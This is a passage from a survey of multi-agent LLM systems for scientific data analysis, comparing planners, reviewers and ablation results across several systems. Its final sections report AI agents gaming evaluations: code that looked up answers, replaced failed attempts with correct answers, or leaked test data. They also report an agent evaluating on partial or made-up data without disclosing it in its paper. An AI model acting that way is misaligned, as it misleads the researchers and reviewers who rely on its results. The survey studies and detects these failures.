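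The budgets were also unequal, because each of the four designs makes several calls. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) found that programs that search automatically for good team designs often produce ones that do little more than sample repeatedly from one model. The solar physics results therefore support doing more work on a problem, but they provide little evidence about whether several agents should do it.

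### Lost information and clean contexts

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical argument for the single agent. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team writes on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Someone who has C could always write the same messages and then decide exactly as the team would. The lowest possible error rate with C is therefore never higher than with M. In brain imaging, a quality control agent might report which scans failed without mentioning that most of them came from one hospital. The agent that trains the classifier would then not know that its sample had become unbalanced.

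The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, but real models use long contexts imperfectly. It also assumes that this agent has all the information. In data analysis, agents run code and open files as they work, so a team may be able to examine more material than fits into one context.

Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require combining several facts, giving the single agent and the teams the same limit on thinking tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, and five kinds of team averaged between 33.3% and 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens the gap nearly closed, with 42.6% for the single agent and 42.3% for the best team. The two approaches also fail on different questions. In one comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a team solved 72 questions that the single agent missed, and the single agent solved 124 that the team missed. The single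 agent tended to stop exploring too early, while the team strayed from the question.

The researchers then damaged the text the agents had to read. The single agent was still ahead when random words replaced 30% of the tokens, but the team was clearly better at 70%. When the researchers instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. An agent's long log of old output probably resembles the irrelevant sentences more than the random words, so the results only modestly support the idea that teams help by keeping contexts clean.

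Some direct evidence for specialisation comes from business data. *A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation* (2026) reports that 93.0% of a five-agent system's answers were free of hallucinations, compared with 72.8% for a single agent. The five-agent system took 57% longer per answer. When its developers removed the agent that extracts patterns from the data before the report is written, the share of hallucination-free answers fell to 85.0%, so this agent was probably one reason for the advantage.

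The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that teams make most sense when their members really differ, for example in their models, permissions or sources of information. Copies of one model with different role names may search more widely, but their agreement is not independent evidence. NEXUS partly meets this standard. Its agents have different tools and instructions, but apart from the model that inspects images, they share a base model and probably many of its blind spots.

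### Stronger base models

As base models improve, a team has fewer of their mistakes to correct, but coordination still adds overhead. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner and executor pair. The pair helped weaker models modestly, and the benefit shrank as the models got better. In the tests of newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the best team raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 34% to 48%, but raised that of GPT-5.2, the model behind NEXUS, only from 45% to 48%. Picking the best of four teams after seeing the results also inflates these gains.

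Factors other than general ability also matter, however. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) gave single agents and teams of three the same limit on model calls for a set of mathematics problems. Teams did better than single agents with gpt-oss-120b but worse with Gemma 4 31B. Developers also still use large teams for work that divides easily. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), one version of the Kimi system can split a task among up to 300 agents, while Anthropic has advised against teams for tasks with many dependencies, which include most coding.

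*CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested two models newer than GPT-5.2 on 105 desktop computer tasks. Adding a planner and a verifier lowered the average score from 63.2% to 60.4% with GPT-5.5 and from 67.9% to 67.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the single agent's file system, where it could store notes and intermediate results, lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 12.4 points. These results suggest that a single agent that can store notes can manage much of the long-running work that designers would otherwise divide among a team, although the tasks were not scientific analyses.

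## Planning agents in weather diagnosis, data pipelines and open-data reports

On the desktop computer tasks, adding a planner and a verifier slightly lowered scores. But when Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HVR-Met*, removed the planner from a system that diagnoses extreme weather, the average score of its reports fell from 3.94 to 1.12 on a scale from 0 to 5. This may be because planning improves the system's judgement, or because the remaining agents cannot work without instructions. Studies of two other systems, one for data pipelines and one for reports on open data, provide limited evidence about planning because neither removed the part that coordinates the work.

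### What planning has to fix

Xu and colleagues attributed most failures in LongDS-Bench to the length of its chains of requests. They divided those failures into three types of error that a planner would have to prevent. In a cascade error, the agent handles the current request correctly but starts from an earlier wrong result. In a state error, it applies the wrong version of a definition, such as a filter the user has since changed. In a memory error, it fails to recall something relevant. Cascade errors were the most common and memory errors were relatively rare, so the agents mainly lacked a reliable record of which results and definitions were still valid.

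Across the five models, accuracy was 44.4% on requests that introduced something new, 32.2% on those that changed a definition, 28.5% on temporary what-if questions and 22.2% on those that went back to an earlier version. The last three kinds build on earlier requests, so they cannot come first. Part of the 47-point drop in accuracy over the course of a task may therefore come from harder requests rather than from the task's length.

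Taking more steps did not clearly improve results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 170 steps per task and averaged 41.6%, while GPT-5.4 took 69 steps and averaged 43.5%. This is only moderate evidence because it compares two different models rather than one model with two step limits. The agents also took about four fewer steps per request late in a task than early on, which left them fewer chances to notice problems.

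Xu and colleagues also cleared the program's stored variables once during each task while keeping the conversation. With GPT-5.4, accuracy on the later requests rose slightly in tasks where the agent had done badly without a reset, and fell substantially where it had done well. They conclude that a reset can remove corrupted results. But they grouped the tasks by their scores without a reset, then measured the change from those same scores. Scores that are unusually low or high by chance tend to move back toward the average on a second attempt, so some of this pattern would appear even if resets had no effect.

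All these agents already had an instruction to break each question into steps and change the plan if needed, so a separate planner has to offer more than that instruction.

### How HVR-Met diagnoses a storm

HVR-Met tries to identify the physical processes behind a gale, rainstorm, snowstorm, cold wave or heat wave. Its planner, called the Decomposer, uses a domain module that Tang and colleagues extracted from 584 research papers and had five senior forecasters check. This Guideline Library lists the maps and indices that matter for each type of event. An index is a number calculated from the data, such as the total water vapour in a column of air. The letters HVR stand for a cycle of three stages:

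1. **Hypothesis:** A data agent retrieves the data and classifies the event. The Decomposer then picks five indices or maps from the library that it expects to be abnormal.
2. **Verification:** Other agents calculate the indices, draw the maps and check the drawings. An agent called the Diagnostician decides whether each one is abnormal. An index must differ clearly from its 20-year average, and a map must show a feature such as a vortex or a cold front.
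3. **Replanning:** If an index or map turns out to be normal, the system records this, picks another from the library and tests again. It stops when it has five abnormal ones, or after 50 turns.

This stopping rule favours confirmation. If one index in ten is unusual on any given day for reasons unrelated to the storm, a search through 50 indices would find about five unusual ones. A report on those five would look well supported unless it also mentioned the 45 that were normal.

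Tang and colleagues tested the system on 100 events, using a language model to score five aspects of each diagnosis from 0 to 5. The language model's scores for the final reports had a correlation of 0.81 with those of human experts. The ablations used GPT-5 as the base model.

| Part removed | Choice of indices and maps | Data | Indices | Maps | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.70 | 4.92 | 4.07 | 4.13 | 3.94 |
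| Decomposer | 3.23 | 2.20 | 3.19 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| Map checker | 4.67 | 4.90 | 4.01 | 2.98 | 3.20 |
| Diagnostician | 2.71 | 4.89 | 4.05 | 4.11 | 3.44 |
| Guideline Library | 1.27 | 4.76 | 2.17 | 3.42 | 0.40 |
| Documentation for indices | 3.97 | 4.64 | 3.23 | 4.08 | 1.57 |
| Example code for maps | 3.90 | 4.69 | 4.01 | 3.88 | 3.45 |

The six falls in the report score from removing one part at a time add up to 10.46 points, more than the full system's score of 3.94. This can happen when the parts form a chain, because removing one part also affects the parts that depend on it.

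### Which work failed without the planner

The data score was 2.20 without the Decomposer and between 4.64 and 4.92 in every version that kept it, although Tang and colleagues write that it stayed in the higher range in all their ablations. On their scale, a 2 for data means that key variables are missing or that the time or area is badly off. The score for the choice of indices and maps without the Decomposer was higher, at 3.23, where a 3 means that most choices suit the type of event and that together they cover moisture, temperature and air movement.

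The system therefore still identified reasonable things to examine but often failed to obtain them. Much of the collapse probably came from missing instructions, because the Decomposer has to list every variable to download, every calculation to run and the layers of each map. The data agent's prompt refers to "required variables" as if such a list already existed.

Removing the library hardly affected data retrieval, but the score for the choice of indices and maps fell to 1.27 and the report score fell to 0.40, even lower than without a planner. The first drop is partly due to the test itself, because the judge scores the choices by how well they follow the library. The drop in the report score is better evidence that a plan without domain knowledge is of little use here. The two ablations also overlap, because the Decomposer is the agent that looks things up in the library.

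The Diagnostician triggers replanning, so the version without it presumably kept its first plan. That version's report score was only 0.50 lower than the full system's, so the first plan apparently mattered much more than the ability to revise it.

### Verification with wrong numbers

Without documentation for the software that calculates indices, the index score fell from 4.07 to 3.23, and the system also chose worse indices and maps. Tang and colleagues explain that the Diagnostician was checking good hypotheses against wrong numbers. It could then reject a correct hypothesis and make the system look for another, or accept a wrong one. Verification can therefore spread an error to a correct part of the analysis.

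The table suggests this was not the main cause of the bad reports. Removing the example code for maps lowered the choice score by 0.80 points and the report score by 0.49. Removing the index documentation lowered the choice score by about as much (0.73 points), but the report score fell by 2.37. Most of the additional drop probably came from wrong numbers that went directly into the reports.

Even the complete system often gets difficult indices wrong. In a separate test of single calculations, which accepted answers within 5% of the true value, GPT-5 got 82.86% of medium-difficulty calculations right but only 31.25% of hard ones. The index scores in the table use a much stricter scale, so they are not error rates. A 2% error would pass the separate test but earn only 1 point out of 5 in the ablation.

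### Backtracking in data pipelines

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes ADP-MA, a system that builds data pipelines, which are sequences of steps that each change a table and pass it on. An agent called the Orchestrator first summarises the data. A second agent, the Architect, divides the work into phases, criticises and revises its plan, and breaks each phase into steps. Temporary agents then write the code for each step and test it on 10, then 100, then 1,000 rows before running it on the full table.

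When a step keeps failing, ADP-MA can backtrack at two levels:

- **Phase level:** it discards the output of the failed step, restores the last good table and divides the phase into steps differently.
- **Plan level:** after repeated failures within a phase, it returns to the planning stage and writes a new plan, keeping the data summary and a log of what went wrong.

In one example, the system had to count modern cities with more than 100,000 people that lie within 0.1 degrees of an ancient Roman city. The first plan used a simple filter. Eleven code revisions did not help, because the task required comparing distances between cities in two datasets. The Architect then wrote a new plan that joined the datasets first, and the run succeeded after 21 model calls.

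Restoring a good table is a sensible way to handle cascade errors, but ADP-MA must first detect the failure. For errors that cause no crash, it relies partly on a Monitor, a set of deterministic checks that run after each step. The Monitor warns if a step removes at least 30% of the rows, makes the table about five times longer, or raises the share of missing values by 20 percentage points. A loss of 90% of the rows counts as critical.

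The 100-row trial exposed a serious mistake in an astronomy task. Three files of hourly measurements had no header row, so the program used the first row of measurements as column names. It then merged the files incorrectly and produced a table 260 times too long, without an error message. The Monitor detected the growth, and the Architect replanned the merge.

Smaller errors can escape these rules. The faulty merge that Yan and colleagues describe, which turned two top-five lists into 25 rows, would be right at the threshold. Placeholder values are a bigger problem. In a review of 105 scientific tasks, Khurana traced 18 failures to codes such as 9999.99 that the program had treated as real measurements, as happened with the −9 in the school example. These codes change neither the number of rows nor the number of missing values, so the Monitor's thresholds would not detect them. Khurana fixed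 this by adding cleaning code to the template that all the coding agents start from.

### Results on 556 tasks

Khurana tested ADP-MA on four benchmarks. The table shows the share of tasks solved with two of the five base models, and the best published single-agent result that Khurana cites.

| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek-3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single-agent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSEval (data science) | 299 | 89.6% | 90.6% | 76.2% |
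| KramaBench (scientific pipelines) | 105 | 41.0% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| DA-Code (hard coding tasks) | 52 | 48.1% | 44.2% | 31.5% |
| AgentBench (database queries) | 100 | 61.0% | 70.0% | 32.0% |

The baseline results come from other papers and mostly used older models. When ADP-MA ran on GPT-4o, its lead shrank to 5 points on DSEval, 5 on KramaBench and 1 on DA-Code, though it was still 24 points on the database queries. A simpler system, smolagents, writes, runs and revises code in a single loop without a separate planning stage. It solved 50.0% of KramaBench with Claude 3.7, an older model than Sonnet 4.5. Khurana writes that ADP-MA needed about a sixth of the time per task, but ADP-MA averaged 6.7 minutes with Sonnet 4.5, within the 6 to 10 minutes given for smolagents.

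KramaBench also shows that an agent can rarely crash and still often give wrong results. With DeepSeek-3.2, no task crashed, but 59% of the results were wrong. With GPT-4o, 40% of all tasks crashed and 26.7% were correct. Among the tasks that did not crash, about 44% were correct with GPT-4o and 41% with DeepSeek, so completed results were about equally reliable with either model.

### An ablation without the planner's removal

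According to Khurana's abstract, the system's mechanisms produce gains that do not depend on the base model. The main ablation tested only two of these mechanisms, plan criticism and code repair, on the 100 database queries with DeepSeek. It never removed the planner, the backtracking or the Monitor.

| Plan criticism | Maximum code repairs | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 61% | 357 s |
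| Yes | 1 | 59% | 43 s |
| Yes | 0 | 59% | 50 s |
| No | 3 | 68% | 133 s |
| No | 0 | 64% | 25 s |

The two versions without plan criticism did best. Khurana explains that the critic raised unlikely cases, such as a filter that returns no rows, and prompted rewrites that introduced errors. The test was too small to be sure that criticism lowered accuracy. In three repeated runs of the full system, 22 of the 100 tasks had mixed results, so two identical runs disagreed on about 15 tasks on average. If the versions with and without criticism also disagreed on 15, the seven-point difference between them would have a p-value of 0.12. The other comparison also favoured the version without criticism, so criticism probably didn't help on these queries, but it may not have done harm.

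The queries were also a poor test of planning, since each concerned a single table of 10 to 50 rows. Khurana expects criticism to be more useful in complex pipelines but did not remove it there. Three smaller experiments used harder tasks:

- **More repairs:** on 20 hard KramaBench tasks, raising the limit on code repairs from three to five increased the number solved from one to three. With seven repairs, the number was two.
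- **Less shared information:** on three tasks with at least three coding agents, the system solved two when each agent received the results of earlier steps. It solved none when the agents worked in parallel and saw only a description of the original data.
- **Replanning after a check:** on eight selected hard tasks, a language model judged whether the answer was plausible and could request a new plan. This corrected three of five wrong answers and did not spoil the three correct ones.

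The last experiment is the closest Khurana comes to measuring replanning. Its result is encouraging, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new plan from the effect of the check that triggered it.

### Preferences between open-data reports

The system in *PublicAgent* answers questions such as how common high blood pressure is among American adults. Its intent agent first makes the question precise, for instance by defining "adult" as 18 or over. In the ablation, the orchestrator did the work of each missing agent. An LLM judge then compared the reduced system's reports with the full system's across 50 questions and five base models.

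Without the analysis agent, the reduced version lost 76 to 100% of comparisons, depending on the base model. Without the agent that finds datasets, it lost 79.5 to 98%. For the other two agents, the paper gives overall figures only by question difficulty. The reduced version lost 71 to 79% of comparisons without the report agent and 81 to 87% without the intent agent. The table shows how often the full system won on two of the judge's four criteria, with ties counted as half a win. The ranges are across base models, but Grok 3 Mini has no result without the report agent.

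| Agent removed | Full system won on factual consistency | Full system won on completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 42–96% | 80–100% |
| Dataset discovery | 64–94% | 82–100% |
| Report writing | 44–96% | 63–100% |
| Intent | 61–98% | 74–100% |

A preference does not show whether either report is right. Suppose both versions give the wrong number on the same 20 of 50 questions, but the full system's reports have a clearer structure and win 45 comparisons. The full system then has a 90% win rate, although both versions have a 40% error rate.

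The judge's criteria make this problem worse. "Factual consistency" means that a report does not contradict itself and that its claims match its own analysis. None of the criteria compare the report with a known correct answer. A report on the school data that used the −9 codes as real scores could give the wrong slope of 0.89 throughout and still be consistent. For completeness, the judge decides which report better covers "intent clarification, data sourcing, analysis steps, and conclusions". This is nearly a list of the four agents' jobs, so a version without one of the agents is at a disadvantage even if its answer is correct.

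With GPT-4o Mini, the full system won 42% of comparisons on factual consistency against the version without an analysis agent, so the judge, if anything, found the reports more consistent without the agent. *PublicAgent* instead interprets this result as evidence that the model needs the agent for factual accuracy. On completeness, the full system won 88% of the same comparisons.

Based on the judge's explanations, the developers also report 243 to 280 complete failures after removing the discovery or analysis agent. Each of these ablations had at most 250 comparisons, so the figures cannot simply be counts of failed reports. A count of reports with the wrong answer would have been more useful.

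### Better judgement or missing instructions

As with CMBAgent, no test removed the planner from ADP-MA, and every version of *PublicAgent* kept its orchestrator. Among these systems, only HVR-Met therefore provides direct evidence of the planner's effect. Without the planner, its score for choosing indices and maps fell by 1.47 points, its data score by 2.72 and its map score by 3.10. The score for choosing indices and maps should have fallen most if the planner had mainly improved judgement, so the losses seem to come mainly from missing instructions.

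The ablation in *AblateCell* avoids part of this problem, because the merged agent still had to plan. The success rate fell sharply, but accuracy in identifying the important components of the cell models fell by only 3.6 percentage points. Separating the roles seems to have helped the system finish its work more than it improved its scientific judgement.

*SANA* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions from large collections of tables, offers a cleaner experiment because its agent can work with or without a plan. The agent works without a planning tool, writes its own plan, or receives a correct sequence of smaller questions. In all three conditions, it also gets the right tables and an idealised tool for analysing them, so mistakes in those steps cannot hide the effect of the plan. Comparing the first two conditions measures the benefit of the agent's own planning, and comparing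 the last two shows how much a better plan could add. However, because everything else is close to perfect, the test cannot show whether a plan helps an agent recover from its own earlier errors, which was the main difficulty in LongDS-Bench.

For HVR-Met, developers could replace the Decomposer with a fixed checklist for each type of event, written by a forecaster, that includes the variables to download. If the reports stayed nearly as good, the other agents would only have needed instructions, but if they became much worse, the planner's judgement about the particular storm would matter. Repeating the ablation with a stronger base model would also help distinguish these two explanations. A better model may need less help with judgement, but an agent that waits for a list of variables will still fail if no other part of the system supplies one.

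## Clinical evidence and research claims with and without a reviewer agent

HVR-Met could hardly work without its planner, because the other agents needed its instructions. A reviewer agent is easier to remove, since the work already exists when the review begins. But a reviewer can make results worse if it objects to correct work and another agent then changes it. AutoXRD's final review seemed to help on ten diffraction questions, though the test was too small to be sure. Two larger systems were also tested with parts removed. The test of GUIDE, which helps to write clinical guidelines, removed its reviewer together with three other parts. The test of FactReview, which checks claims in research papers, instead removed the steps that supply the review with evidence.

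### The error rate after review

Whether a review helps depends on five quantities:

- **e**, the initial error rate
- **c**, the catch rate, or share of wrong results that the reviewer rejects
- **r**, the share of caught errors that the system then repairs
- **f**, the false-alarm rate, or share of correct results that the reviewer rejects
- **d**, the damage rate, or share of false alarms that turn a correct result into a wrong one

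After one round of review, the error rate is

e(1 − cr) + (1 − e)fd.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results, of which 300 are wrong (e = 0.30). The reviewer catches 180 of the wrong results (c = 0.6) and the agent repairs 144 of those (r = 0.8), which leaves 156. The reviewer also rejects 70 of the 700 correct results (f = 0.1), and the agent gets 14 of those wrong when it revises them (d = 0.2). The total is 170 wrong results, so the error rate falls from 30% to 17%.

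Review raises the error rate when (1 − e)fd is greater than ecr. With the rates above, this happens when the initial error rate is below 4%. An agent that starts at 2% would end at 3%, because nearly all the results the reviewer can question are already correct.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, combines the four review rates into two: the share of wrong results that become right (cr) and the share of right results that become wrong (fd). If an agent is right 75% of the time, cr must be more than three times fd for review to raise accuracy. If it is right 95% of the time, cr must be more than 19 times fd, so a review that makes more than about 5% of correct results wrong cannot raise accuracy. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

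*MatSciBench* (2025) tested five models that reviewed their own answers to materials science questions. The review improved 233 answers and worsened 342. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer correct answers to begin with. In 70% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had identified a problem that did not exist.

An ablation usually shows only the net effect of these changes. In Reitich's example, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 arithmetic problems right before reviewing its own answers and 183 afterwards. The review could have made eight correct answers wrong and fixed none, or made 17 wrong and fixed all nine original errors. A designer would respond differently to the two cases, because a reviewer that fixes every error mainly needs fewer false alarms.

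### All five quantities in one experiment

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured every term of the formula. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, made one attempt at each of 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Different reviewers then judged the same solutions without seeing the correct answers, and Gemini revised each rejected solution once. The reviewers included Gemini itself and gpt-oss-20b, a model from another developer.

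| | Reviewed by gpt-oss-20b | Reviewed by Gemini itself |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 48% | 48% |
| Errors caught | 27 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Caught errors repaired | 12 of 27 | 9 of 41 |
| False alarms | 1 of 52 | 18 of 52 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 0 of 1 | 3 of 18 |
| Errors after review | 36% | 42% |

The reviewer with the higher catch rate was less useful because it rejected many correct answers and its criticism led to fewer repairs. Only the improvement with gpt-oss-20b is statistically significant (p = 0.0005, compared with p = 0.15 for self-review). The difference in final accuracy between the two reviewers could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

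Self-review did little damage only because Gemini usually kept its answer when the criticism was wrong. It rejected 18 correct answers during review but changed only three of them, all to wrong ones. If it had changed all 18 to wrong ones, the error rate would have risen from 48% to 57%. The damage rate therefore depends on the revising agent as well as the reviewer, and the same reviewer could be harmful if the revising agent accepted criticism more often.

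If the other rates stayed the same, this self-review would break even at an initial error rate of about 24%. That figure is very rough because it depends on only three spoiled answers. A third reviewer, Llama 3.1 8B, could solve almost none of the problems. It rejected two solutions, changed no final answers and doubled the number of tokens used.

The benefit of self-review still varies between newer models. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judged whether errors in a simulation invalidated a recommendation, then reviewed their own judgments. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 judgments and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, for almost no net gain.

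### GUIDE: clinical evidence with experts and parallel agents

A clinical guideline recommends treatments based on published studies. Its writers search for relevant studies, select suitable ones, copy out their results, judge how trustworthy the evidence is and write a recommendation. In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) built a system that divides this work between language models and medical experts.

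Two agents with different base models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, independently do the same work, from the search to the assessment of the evidence. An "AI reviewer" compares their outputs and alerts an expert when they disagree. During the search, for example, it alerts the expert if the numbers of records differ by more than 30%, or if fewer than half of all the records appear in both searches. The expert then decides, and an assistant agent turns the expert's instructions into commands. This reviewer has a narrower role than the one in EDM-ARS, which can send work back on its own.

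Lin and colleagues tested GUIDE on 12 clinical questions from eye-care guidelines by NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England. They tested each step separately, using NICE's own materials as the input and reference answer. For the ablation, they kept only the output of a single GPT-4.1 agent at each step.

| Outcome | Full system | Single agent | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference studies found (recall) | 88.9% | 79.8% | 0.008 |
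| Selected studies that match the reference (precision) | 84.6% | 66.1% | 0.010 |
| Data items omitted | 1.98% | 14.7% | 0.027 |
| Agreement on risk of bias | 82.8% | 69.5% | 0.002 |
| Agreement on certainty of the evidence | 86.1% | 68.8% | < 0.001 |
| Recommendations exactly consistent | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | not given |

With only 12 questions, the size of each effect is uncertain. The 95% interval for recall is 85 to 93% with the full system and 74 to 86% with the single agent. For precision, the intervals are 78 to 91% and 59 to 74%. Omissions changed the most in relative terms but have the highest p-value of the five, perhaps because they were concentrated in a few questions. Lin and colleagues also report that data extraction accuracy fell from 98.02% to 85.30%, but this is the same finding as the rise in omissions, because accuracy and the omission rate add up to 100% in each version.

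The single-agent version lacked the AI reviewer, the assistant, the expert and the second agent, so the comparison cannot show how much of the loss came from removing the reviewer. If GPT-4.1 misses a number, DeepSeek-R1 has to find it, the reviewer has to detect the difference, and the expert has to check the original study. Removing any one of these three steps might have lost most of the benefit. During data extraction, a short program that compares two tables might have done the reviewer's job.

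Some of the losses clearly involve the expert. The single agent often judged that a trial had concealed its treatment assignments properly because the word "sealed" appeared in the text, while experts noticed that other necessary details were missing. But experts did not take part in the recommendations step, so that prior knowledge of the guidelines would not influence the result, and that step started from NICE's evidence. The drop from ten matches to six therefore seems to come from replacing a panel of agents with one agent, though it may be due to chance, since a difference of four questions out of 12 has a p-value of at least 0.125.

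Every error that remained in the full system's extracted data was a missing number that had triggered no alert. The reviewer flags only mismatches, so it could not detect a number that both agents had left out. The agents made the same omissions even though they used models from different developers.

Omissions were much more common outside eye care. On 20 questions from cardiology, endocrinology, gastroenterology and respiratory medicine, the full system omitted 18.87% of the data items, even with the reviewer, the second agent and a senior specialist. This is more than the single agent omitted in the original test. Lin and colleagues did not repeat the ablation in these specialties, so the single agent may have done even worse there. Still, review did not guarantee the low omission rate of 1.98% beyond the one set of questions where it was measured.

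### FactReview: checking claims with and without running the code

In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) removed parts of a review one at a time. Their system lists the claims in a research paper and looks for evidence about each. One agent searches the literature, another checks derivations, a third compares the paper with its code, and a fourth checks whether the experiments could support the conclusions. A further agent can run the code if it is available. A language model then judges the evidence, and an ordinary program applies fixed rules to label each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

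FactReview's false support rate is the share of flawed or questionable claims it labels as supported, and its coverage is the share of sound claims it labels as supported. A reviewer that accepted everything would score 100% on both, so neither figure means much without the other. Human annotators decided which claims were sound in 300 papers, mostly on machine learning.

| Version | Papers | False support | Coverage |
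|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 300 | 6.8% | 77.6% |
| Full system with a lenient standard of evidence | 300 | 10.4% | 84.7% |
| Without the experimental design check | 300 | 12.7% | 80.2% |
| Language model assigns the labels | 300 | 12.4% | 80.9% |
| Full system | 28 with code | 6.5% | 80.0% |
| Without an execution plan | 28 with code | 7.6% | 78.2% |
| Without execution | 28 with code | 8.0% | 76.8% |

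Removing the design check raised the number of falsely supported claims from 207 to about 387 out of 3,050. Yue and colleagues give no intervals for their ablations, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. A change in strictness alone doesn't explain it either, because the lenient version accepts more sound claims than the version without the design check and still falsely supports fewer. This agent works from the paper alone, so reading carefully with a specific question in mind can help considerably.

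The evidence for execution is weaker. The 28 papers contain 510 flawed or questionable claims, so rates of 6.5% and 8.0% are about 33 and 41 false endorsements. By the McNemar test, this difference of eight is significant only if execution added no more than two false endorsements of its own. Claims from the same paper are also related, and execution produced usable evidence for only eight papers. Removing the execution plan raises the rate from 6.5% to 7.6%, a difference of about six claims. The reference labels add some uncertainty too, since two independent annotators agreed on 82.6% of claims in a test sample.

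A stricter reviewer endorses fewer false claims but also accepts fewer sound ones. Running the code improved both figures, raising coverage by 3.2 points and lowering false support by 1.5, as one would expect if it gave the reviewer new information.

The average also understates what a successful run might contribute, because code execution produced no usable result for 20 of the 28 papers. If the other eight papers each had a typical number of flawed claims, they had about 146 in total. Eight fewer false endorsements among those would be an improvement of about 5 points, roughly as large as the effect of the design check. This estimate is rough because the papers whose code works may differ from the rest.

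How the labels are assigned also matters. When a language model replaced the program and applied the complete labelling rules to the same evidence, false support rose from 6.8% to 12.4%, meaning that the model accepted more bad claims.

### Repairing code before a review can use it

FactReview has to get a paper's code working before it can gather evidence from it. It is allowed to fix file paths, software versions and launch settings, but not to change the experiment. It planned 56 runs for the 28 papers. Without repairs, 24 runs gave valid results. Three rounds of repairs added seven, four and one, for a total of 36. A fourth round would probably have added little, and most of the remaining 20 runs may have needed something repairs could not supply, such as missing data.

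A completed experiment does not necessarily support the claim it was meant to test. Fourteen papers had at least one completed experiment, but only eight had a result that matched the dataset, metric and model in the claim. Without checking for this match, FactReview might have cited a successful run on the wrong dataset as support. Execution is also expensive. The average cost was $14.40 for papers with a completed experiment, compared with $3.20 for the model calls across all papers.

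A paper on generating 3D city scenes contained one faulty claim that a reader could catch from the text and another that FactReview caught by running the code. The paper said that a particular module contributed most to image quality, but its own results showed that another module mattered more than three times as much. It also claimed that users could control the scenes with written instructions. When FactReview ran the code with "university campus" and then "industrial district", the program passed identical descriptions to the image generator both times. A baseline that gave a model the paper and the code's documentation in a single call had labelled this claim as supported.

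### Reviews of 936 studies by AI agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues on a much larger experiment, in which agents reviewed each other's research. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents belonging to 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, most of them about small language models. They shared their code and data, and one laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for a total of $52.65, or less than four cents each.

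Some of the journal's referees read only the text. In a test, they found the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, a catch rate of 69%. They then made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which openly disclosed the limitation, a false-alarm rate of 63%. If 30% of all drafts had a hidden flaw, an objection from such a referee would raise the probability of a flaw only to 32%. With 16 drafts these rates are imprecise, but there is no sign that the referees could distinguish a hidden weakness from a disclosed one.

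A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%) and minor ones in 24 of 120 (20%), so the referees had some idea of which problems were serious. But an agent that revised its conclusion after every major criticism would have done so unnecessarily about half the time.

These two results are not a direct comparison. The editor tested criticisms that text-only referees had already made, so the figures don't measure how many flaws a reviewer that runs code from the start would catch. Running the scripts reduced false alarms but could not reveal a flaw that no referee had suspected. A script can also contain mistakes.

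Reading code takes less work than running it. When the referees were unavailable, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent inspected its own code, found leaked answers and withdrew its study. Without the leak, the study's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer significant. Three submissions are too few to estimate how often reading code catches errors, but a referee who read only the text would have missed these faults unless the text mentioned them.

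### What independent evidence adds to a second opinion

A reviewer that reads only the final report can check it for consistency and against its own knowledge, but it cannot discover a step that the report leaves out. Luo and colleagues found such omissions when they tested Agent Laboratory, which automates research projects. In two of 20 runs, it evaluated a method on part of the dataset or on data it had made up. The resulting papers didn't mention this, but the evidence was in the code and logs.

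*Beyond fabrication* (2026) suggests that this kind of error is common in papers written by agents. The papers failed 52% of the checks that compared them with their code and 38% of those that traced numbers to their source. They failed only about 1% of the checks for more blatant misconduct, such as writing a result directly into the code. A second model that reads the same paper is unlikely to find most of these mismatches, however capable it is.

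Access to the full record can also make errors easier to repair. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) gave audit agents the code, data and reports from every stage of an investigation. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, an auditor reached an F1 score of 96.5% (a measure that combines precision and recall), though real mistakes may be harder to find. The audit agents also found a real case in which the system had used test data while developing a model. Because the record contained a saved version of every stage, the researchers could identify the round in which this happened, return to an earlier version and repeat the work.

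Running code is useful evidence only if the run could have turned out differently. In the school example, rerunning the program that treated −9 as a real score would give the same wrong slope. To find the mistake, a reviewer needs information that the first analysis did not use, such as the survey's documentation.

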